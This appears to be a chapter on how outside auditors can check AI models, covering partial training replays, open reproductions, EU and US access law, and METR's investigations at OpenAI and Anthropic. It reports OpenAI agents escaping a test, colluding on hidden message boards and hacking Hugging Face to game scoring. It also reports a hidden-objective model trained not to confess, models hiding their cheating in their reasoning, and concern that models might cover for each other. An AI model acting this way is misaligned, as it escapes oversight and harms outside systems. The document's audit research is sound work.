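An auditor can use less computing by repeating only part of the training. If the developer saves the model's state at 1,000 points, an auditor with the data and code can rerun ten randomly chosen segments with 1% of the original computing and compare the results. The results won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they do the calculations in a different order. This check can catch a developer that lied about most of its data. But if someone slipped 250 poisoned documents into one segment,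 the auditor has only a 1% chance of choosing that segment.

### Do AI auditors save labour?

AI can greatly reduce the cost of marking. Suppose a model marks all 50,000 answers in the output test and flags 500 as wrong. Reading the answers takes about as much computing as writing them did. A pharmacist then checks the 500, plus 3,000 drawn at random from those the model passed. The pharmacist's check takes 58 hours instead of 833 and costs $8,750 instead of $125,000. If the 3,000 contain no errors, probably fewer than one in a thousand of the answers the model passed are wrong.

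Investigations are harder to delegate to AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days at OpenAI's offices. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that the investigators had relied on AI to analyse the transcripts, specifically a model responsible for some of the misconduct. The commenter argued that this method would fail completely if models were covering for one another. Using a model from another developer and having people read a random sample of the transcripts would reduce that risk.

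More computing doesn't settle what ambiguous evidence means. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at METR and Anthropic with considerable uncertainty.

### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies have given it access and free tokens. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Still, Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a complaint that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the assessments that companies and governments request.

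Free tokens from a developer make an evaluator less independent, because the developer can stop supplying them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess. A public fund or a compulsory fee on developers could pay for the tokens instead. An auditor of an open-weight model can avoid the problem by running the model on chips rented from someone other than the developer.

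The hospital can afford to test its own assistant, which costs about $125,000 even with a pharmacist marking every answer. It couldn't reasonably pay for a search of the training data behind a commercial model, and having every hospital commission one would be wasteful. If 1,000 customers shared the cost of a $5 million audit of the model, each would pay $5,000 and could spend the rest of its budget testing its own instructions and drug guide.

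Other burdens fall on the developer no matter who pays the auditor. Charnock and colleagues mention the staff time needed to set up safeguards and supervise outsiders, and possible delays to a model's release. Some assessments last more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A developer can save negotiating time by following a common standard and appointing one person to deal with evaluators. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a company at regular intervals over examining each model at release, which would also make a delay less likely.

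Only the developer can index its complete training data or produce proofs about its secret weights. The proofs are still too slow to produce for every answer. The index is much easier to justify, because the developer builds it once and every later auditor can search it.

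## Can an open reproduction stand in for access to the original?

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can build a searchable index of it. An auditor who can't access the commercial model behind the hospital's assistant might study one of these open models instead, or try to rebuild the commercial one from its developer's description. How much the auditor can learn about the original this way depends on what is open and on the claim being audited.

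### Three things called open

Most models called open source are only open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models and code for running them, but not the code that trained them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) discusses "open-washing", in which a company claims a model is open to gain reputational or legal benefits without releasing everything needed to make it fully open.

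A developer can also publish its method (the training stages, reward rules and settings) without releasing the weights. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) published its training code but couldn't release its models' weights, because the training had used restricted clinical data. A fully open model comes with weights, training data and training code.

| What is public | What an auditor can do | What the auditor still can't check |
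|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run any output test or white-box test on a copy that nobody can change | What the training data contained |
| Method | Look for steps likely to cause faults; attempt a rebuild | Whether the developer followed the method; how its model behaves |
| Weights, data and code | All of the above; search the data; repeat parts of the training | How a hospital or bank has set the model up |

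*What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers disclosed about the early training of 41 selected models. It classifies 27 as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible.

If the hospital's assistant runs on an open-weight model, the auditor can test the actual weights and doesn't need a substitute. But the assistant's filters and instructions also affect its answers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the open-weight model R1, rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and superior with the company's separate risk control system, which isn't included when someone downloads R1.

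### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Newer models have since overtaken it, so its scores and costs are out of date, but it is still a good example of how much can be established from a published method.

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. The training software then calculated for each answer

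(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four of the 16 answers earn one point and the rest none, each correct answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 went through further stages, including training on about 800,000 examples. The paper reports how many examples there were in each subject.

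An auditor can learn things from this paper that testing might never reveal. DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite some early reasoning traces in a friendly first-person style, which it admits may win unwarranted trust. The reward for harmless answers also depended partly on the reasoning. Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon describes a small training run in which a model whose reasoning affected its score became less likely to mention its own cheating, so clean traces from R1 deserve extra caution.

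DeepSeek did not publish the training data for DeepSeek-R1. A contributor to a forum thread on the model noted that the code for data processing and training was missing too. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from.

### What the rebuilds matched

Hugging Face's *Open R1* set out to build the missing parts in three steps. It planned to reproduce first the small models that DeepSeek had made by training existing models on R1's answers, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole training process from an untuned model to a finished one. Hugging Face announced in May 2025 that it had completed the first step, but it hasn't reported finishing the other two on its project page.

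For the first step, Hugging Face collected 350,000 checked reasoning traces from R1 and trained a model with 7 billion weights. It then compared this model with DeepSeek's small model, which had the same starting point:

| Test | Hugging Face's copy | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8% | 52.4% |
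| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4% | 37.4% |

The reproduction scored lower than DeepSeek's model on MATH-500, by more than chance would easily explain. The difference on AIME means little, because the test has only 30 problems and scores vary between runs. Hugging Face measured DeepSeek's model at 50.8% on AIME on another occasion, while DeepSeek had reported 55.5%. DeepSeek also hadn't said how many answers per question it averaged for each test.

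Hugging Face showed that a small model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 can reason about as well as DeepSeek's own small model. But R1 wrote the training examples, so the result can't show how R1 learned to reason.

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained many answers written by them. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't copied examples. But other labs' attempts at replication suggested to him that DeepSeek's training method probably worked well enough without copying.

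### From the rebuild back to the original

The core of Tunstall's argument is sound. If the recipe needed copied examples, DeepSeek would have had to copy. But other labs got strong results from reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek probably didn't need to copy, though it might have done so anyway.

Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the recipe works without copying, and a 30% chance that DeepSeek copied even if it does. The probability that DeepSeek copied is then

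0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58

A convincing rebuild shows that the recipe works without copied examples, which lowers the probability to 0.30. Only evidence about DeepSeek's own training could lower it further, because more successful rebuilds wouldn't show what DeepSeek did.

A reproduction can't settle whether the original has a particular flaw, either. Suppose an auditor rebuilds the dosing model from its developer's published method, and the copy allows a dose of paracetamol two hours too early. This shows that the method can produce the error, but the original may not make it, because it may have been trained on better data or corrected later. The auditor should put the same questions to the original. The original could also make the error even if the copy doesn't.

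A published description usually leaves out details that affect the result. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), AI agents tried to repeat a published social science study. Working from the methods section alone, they reliably reached its main conclusions but matched its exact figures about 1% of the time or less. When they had the original code, they matched every figure.

Training a language model is hard to repeat exactly, even with the code and data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) warns that retraining its models from the public data gives slightly different results on different devices. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model generates some of its own training material at random, so each rerun trains on different examples.

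Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues trained the largest of their fully open medical models twice with the same recipe and data (*MeditronFO*, 2026). The two versions scored 71.1% and 69.6% on a test of 1,273 medical exam questions. That difference could easily be chance, but on at least 19 questions one version was right and the other wrong. An auditor can therefore use one version to estimate another's average score, but not to explain why the other gave a particular answer.

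Different training data can make a much larger difference. Google publishes the weights of its medical model MedGemma-27B but not its training data. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained the general model Google had started from on their own public medical data, as a control for their experiments and not as a rebuild of MedGemma. Their model averaged 58.65% on five medical benchmarks, against 63.75% for MedGemma. But when three AI judges compared the two models' answers to cases written by clinicians, their model won 57.1% of the comparisons by majority verdict, counting ties as half. An auditor who had studied only their model would have underestimated MedGemma on the benchmarks and overestimated it on the clinicians' cases.

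### Rebuilding a model with a secret

An open reproduction is most useful for testing whether an audit method works. Anthropic's auditing game used a non-public model that secretly tried to please reward models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a public version of that model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The open reproduction began with the same invented documents about scoring errors as the original. Its developers then replaced the original's reinforcement learning with training on pairs of answers, in which the model learned to prefer the answer that exploited the errors more heavily. Finally, they had Claude interrogate the model and trained the model not to confess. The finished model exploited even errors left out of the preference training, and almost never revealed its aim under questioning.

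Two methods that had worked on Anthropic's model failed on the copy. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. These had revealed information about the scoring errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original, respectively, but both rates were close to zero in 100 attempts on the copy.

The first method's failure is weak evidence that the copy differs from the original, since a method with a 1.2% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 30% of the time. The second method's failure can't reasonably be chance. But the copy had both a different starting model and different training against confessing, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the second method fail.

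A sparse autoencoder did provide a clue, a part of the copy's internal activity that increased both when the copy exploited the scoring errors and when it read the documents about them. The autoencoder had been trained only on the ordinary Llama model, so auditors might not need to train a new one for every suspect model. In the ordinary model, however, the same part responded mainly to scientific and technical text, and nobody tested whether auditors who didn't know the secret could have interpreted it.

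An auditor who wants to use a method on a closed model should therefore first try it on several copies trained in different ways. If the method works on all of them, it is more likely to work on the closed model.

### Fully open models and their data

Switzerland's Apertus project, led by two universities and the national supercomputing centre, released a new version of its fully open models in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights that can also process images and sound. The project publishes a list of all the training datasets, with exact versions and licences. It says it left out pages whose owners had opted out of such use, even pages it had collected before the opt-out. An auditor can check that claim by searching the data for those websites.

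*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open model, released with copies of its weights from every major training stage. If the finished model gives wrong dosing intervals, an auditor can ask each copy the same questions and find the stage where the error first appears. The data from that stage is the best place to look for the cause.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, rates their openness out of 100 in its *Openness Index*. Olmo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the 70-billion-weight Apertus model each score 89, while some closed models score 6.

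An audit of published training data can find examples that overlap with the benchmarks used to test a model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared their 600,361 training examples, mostly medical questions with answers written by an AI model, with the benchmarks they planned to use. They removed 4,197 overlapping examples, most of them from two public question sets. If those examples had stayed in, the models' scores would have partly reflected memorization.

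A clinician then read 60 examples from an earlier version and rejected 10. Because the sample was small, the true share of bad examples could have been from about 9% to 28%. The team changed its process to regenerate cut-off answers and drop questions the AI never answered correctly. In the final version, two AI judges flagged between 9.7% and 12.2% of sampled examples. These judges had found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims, so they probably missed errors in the final data too.

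The data in this collection is fully open, but the model that wrote the answers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is only open-weight. An auditor can read every answer but can't search the model's training data to find where a medical error came from.

### How far open models trail

Xu, Turki and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones. In late 2025, *Olmo 3* reported that Ai2's untuned model with 32 billion weights was within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and programming.

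The best open-weight models in turn trail the best closed ones. In April, the leading open-weight models scored 54 on a general index and the leading closed model scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier but was still nine points behind the best closed model. A hospital that insists on public training data therefore has to accept a larger gap from the best closed models than one that needs only the weights.

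In medicine, the best of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' fully open models averaged 54.56% on the five benchmarks, up from 48.35% for its starting model. That closed 40% of the gap to MedGemma, which isn't a leading closed model. The training also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 63.4% to 42.9%, a serious drawback for an assistant that must obey the hospital's standing instructions.

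### Proving which data made a model

A developer could answer the main objection to open reproductions by proving that its own model came from the stated data. Cryptographic proofs of a full training run are still far too slow, but anyone can check part of the training by repeating it if the developer publishes the data, the code and enough copies of the weights saved during training.

The first version of Apertus's larger model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same as the example model. Training the example model costs almost $9 million in chip rent, so repeating 1% of Apertus's training would cost about $90,000. A closed developer could also let an auditor repeat part of its model's training confidentially.

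### Choosing the open model outright

A hospital or bank could avoid needing a stand-in by using an open model. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2025) emphasises that users can run R1 on their own machines and adapt it without paying licence fees. For *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ran models locally to keep medical data private, but their chip's memory limited them to models with at most 8 billion weights. They included an early OLMo model because it was completely transparent, alongside a Llama model with better reasoning scores.

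Public training data would help a bank most with back-testing, because an auditor could check the model's cut-off date instead of relying on the supplier's word.

Openness doesn't make up for wrong answers, though. Suppose a hospital's nurses ask 20,000 questions a year about forbidden doses. A closed assistant that wrongly approves one in 2,000 would make 10 dangerous errors, and an open one that wrongly approves one in 1,000 would make 20. By choosing the open one, the hospital would accept 10 extra errors a year for a better chance of finding a hidden flaw that may not exist. The open model is a better choice if the two perform about equally on the hospital's own questions, or if a simple program outside the model checks every dose.

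The hospital would also take over work that a commercial supplier normally does, such as running the machines, fixing faults and testing each new version. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues state that their models are not intended for clinical use and that they have no evidence of how using them would affect patients. A hospital that used one would have to produce that evidence itself.

Misuse is a stronger argument against publishing a powerful model than against using one that is already public. DeepSeek warns that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its safeguards, and a developer can't recall downloaded copies. But a hospital adds little to that danger by running a model that is already public. A developer has better reason to refuse to publish its most capable model for outside audits, though it could still let auditors examine the weights under controlled conditions.

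## What access do outside auditors get, in law and in practice?

A developer that keeps its weights and training data secret can usually decide which outsiders see them. European law limits that freedom for some systems, but gives access rights mainly to public authorities. American law gives outsiders much less access, so the most thorough audits of American AI companies have depended on agreements that the companies were free to refuse.

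### What European authorities can demand

The bank's system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 74, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must give the national authorities that enforce the Act full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test the system, as far as they need it for their work.

An authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act and has either exhausted the tests and checks that the data and documents allow or found them insufficient. DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to delete this power. Putting data before code makes sense, since code alone rarely shows how a trained model will behave.

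The Act mentions weights in its rules on notified bodies, but not in Article 74. Notified bodies are independent testing organisations approved by governments, and many medical devices need a certificate from one before they can go on sale in the EU. The Act lets a notified body ask for an AI device's training data and, as a last resort, for access to the trained model and its parameters. If the dosing assistant needed such a certificate, a third-party auditor could examine its weights before any nurse used it. The bank's system doesn't need this check, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

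The duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the bank's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, such as the commercial language model inside the bank's system, come under separate rules. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate such a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

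The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Before then, it had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to the Mythos model, and it confirmed an agreement on 1 June, according to PPC Land (2026).

This split between authorities could slow an investigation. A national authority that asks the bank's supplier for training data may get only the examples used for fine-tuning, because the supplier never had the rest. The Commission would have to get the rest from the model's developer. Neither article gives a right of access to hospitals, patients' groups or auditors they hire.

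### Three readings of "appropriate"

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can choose to sign, comes closer to helping outside evaluators. Signatories must give them "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. It says only that appropriate access may follow best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" processes. They propose one access level for each:

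| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (best practice) | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 (state of the art) | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| AL3 (more innovative) | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

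The information can include details of the training data, how the developer set up the product, internal test results and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues chose the levels partly by surveying what companies already do, and they expect the meaning of each standard to change. If any of the three standards is enough, a developer can currently satisfy the code by giving auditors black-box access and very little information.

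The levels are meant for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. They suit other claims less well because each level combines a type of model access with an amount of information. An auditor comparing the bank's approval rates for two groups needs many queries and the complete list of applications, but not the weights. An auditor looking for planted medical falsehoods needs to search all the training data, but could start without grey-box access. Both would do better to request model access and information separately.

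AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that Charnock and colleagues discuss, requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. This is a better principle than requiring a fixed level of access, but the developer and the evaluator can still disagree about how much is enough.

### What American rules guarantee

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the requirement will apply to developers that make the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A hospital couldn't use a finding of full compliance to work out how often a developer's model approves a dangerous dose.

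California's SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in.

At the federal level, six AI companies have promised audits but have no legal duty to admit auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their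 technical safety controls by 31 January 2027.

The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no binding deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments that do have deadlines don't specify what an auditor may see. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who gets no more access than an ordinary customer.

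An executive order of 2 June lets companies submit their most powerful models to the federal government up to 30 days before release, but doesn't require it. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act would have experts outside the companies check whether the companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

In early December 2026, the main rules stood as follows:

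| Rule | Status | Who gets access | What they are entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities | Documents and data; source code as a last resort |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, through an interface or other means |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Independent evaluators | "Appropriate" access |
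| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | An auditor whom the developer commissions | A compliance audit; the public gets a summary |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor whom the company hires | Nothing specific |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | The federal government | Models that companies choose to submit |

American rules on medical software and bank models bind the supplier or the bank, but don't entitle an outside auditor to examine the underlying language model. An American hospital therefore has to secure access for its auditor by contract. A large hospital chain may have enough bargaining power to do this, but a single clinic probably doesn't.

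### Four levels of assurance

How much trust an audit deserves depends on both which files the auditor received and whether the auditor checked that they were genuine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor can mainly judge one system and relies more on what the company provides. As the levels rise, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole company, including staff decisions, security and models used only internally.

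In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced models. They recommended that the leading companies aim for AAL-2 in the near term. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result.

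Suppose the bank's supplier claims that it removed every mention of applicants' ethnicity from its fine-tuning data. An auditor who trusted the supplier could search the files it handed over. A more demanding auditor could also interview the engineers and compare the files with the supplier's internal records. To rule out deception, the auditor would need proof that the supplier trained the model on those files and no others. Such proof is still impractical for a full training run.

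Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An audit of the dosing assistant might lapse when the supplier replaces the model or the hospital rewrites the standing instructions. Otherwise the hospital could keep displaying a certificate for a system its nurses no longer use.

Most outside assessments in early 2026 fell well short of these proposals. Brundage and colleagues write that most assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Companies that gave more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and these companies could strongly influence what the evaluators examined, when they examined it, and what they published. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators got inconsistent access to models, often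 couldn't verify the information they received, and had days rather than weeks to do their work.

Companies let some outsiders test models before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early versions and let them apply their own methods. The teams assessed abilities such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. None of these tests would give the hospital an error rate for dosing questions.

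### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much more intrusive than a normal pre-release test. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. The attack began during an OpenAI hacking test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored their work.

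METR and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigators at first had two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search could miss agents that helped plan the attack but didn't carry it out. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the final visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the main message board. They already had some of these transcripts.

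To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The hospital's auditor could do the same with 100 occasions when nurses are known to have used the assistant, looking for each in the log. If 5% of conversations were missing from the log, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

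METR had already described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, and The Decoder summarises its list. The investigators received only part of it:

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents; not the main model, about 95% |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 with raw reasoning; most lacked a small part |
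| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
| For still deeper work, models retrained without some of the data | None |

OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model after the attack, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing what had caused the behaviour. For example, many agents had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. With access to the model, the investigators could have replaced those tasks with possible ones and counted how many agents still cheated. Instead, they had to infer the agents' motives from messages and reasoning traces, and these may leave out what drove a decision.

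The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after the investigation's cut-off date of 13 July. OpenAI's 37-page report covers a longer period than the outside investigation, according to Fortune (2026), but METR didn't see it before publication and didn't check its claims. The audit therefore gives good evidence about what the agents did in one week in July, but almost none about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

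OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR was also aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it admits that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this influence, which no redaction statement can reveal, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been different if OpenAI had been legally required to let METR in.

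### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 lasted much longer. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing to this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

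METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate depends partly on how one analyses the scores. One measure gives 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

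Readers who want to judge those choices can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

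METR partly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's claims with a private version of the report and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

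An auditor of the dosing assistant could be in a similar position. Suppose the auditor searches the developer's training data and reports, "We found no false dosing advice, but we can't describe the data or our searches." The hospital would have to rely on the auditor's skill, because no outsider could notice if the auditor had searched for "paracetamol" but forgotten "acetaminophen". The developer could reduce this problem by letting the auditor publish the search terms, which reveal nothing about how the developer trained the model.

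### What developers fear

Companies refuse access mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes work out a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data or copy its abilities using only an ordinary developer interface. Deeper access makes this easier.

An auditor may need only the probabilities a model gives to words to work out the width of its last layer. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, where *d* is that width, by a fixed grid of weights to produce a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. However many questions the auditor asks, at most *d* of the resulting lists of scores can be linearly independent. If the auditor collected 10,000 complete lists and found that only 8,192 were independent, *d* would have to be 8,192. Charnock and colleagues mention this kind of reverse engineering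 as a risk of grey-box access.

The developer can make this much harder by returning only the scores the audit needs. An auditor who wants to know how close the bank's model came to refusing a loan needs the scores for "approve" and "refuse", but not for 50,000 other tokens.

Theft is a more serious worry, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Someone who learns how a developer's safety filters work could also use that knowledge to bypass them. Attackers target evaluators too. In May 2026, METR learned that hackers were systematically probing its public systems, possibly to get access to advanced models. At the same time, a bug in its website made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The data was meant to cover only public models but mistakenly included some sensitive outputs. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that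 the attackers had used it.

To limit the damage that one such mistake could do, METR divides information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Since the incidents, METR has also hired a head of security and separated its public website from its internal systems.

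These precautions matter most when the auditor keeps the developer's secrets on its own machines. If the weights stay with the developer, a thief who breaks into the auditor's systems can't copy them. The auditor could still run a gradient search or train a probe through a controlled interface, an arrangement called de facto white-box access.

To protect documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use. A developer can give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically, show them only what their task requires, and record every file they open. It can keep the most sensitive papers in a reading room on its premises, and screen and escort everyone who enters. Confidentiality agreements provide a legal remedy if an auditor leaks something, but they may not prevent an evaluator who works for several companies from unintentionally carrying one company's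 ideas to another.

Brundage and colleagues would let a company share some information with only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict agreement. If that is still too risky, an AI model could read the material and summarise it for the auditor. As with summaries of reasoning traces, someone both sides trust should compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

Auditors who work on the developer's premises also have test questions to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues argue that it is difficult to fully trust evaluators' independence or results if they lack enough privacy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that evaluators testing through Anthropic's interface use settings that prevent the company from storing the content. This helps, but the evaluators have to trust that the settings work as described.

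Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Google supported the project. Developers have useful knowledge about security, but an access standard would be more credible if the companies that must comply with it didn't pay to develop it.

The remaining objection is that handling requests takes staff time. That is reasonable for a small company that receives ten different requests in a month, but it is a weaker reason for large developers to refuse every request, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked with outside evaluators.

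None of these objections justifies withholding everything. A developer doesn't risk theft of the weights by disclosing what it trained a model to predict, which version answered a question, and when it last changed the model. The hospital's instructions and logs contain patients' details but few of the developer's secrets. If a developer cites trade secrets, the auditor should ask which items contain them and request the rest.

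### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

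Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

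Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the confidential parts and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It requires evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

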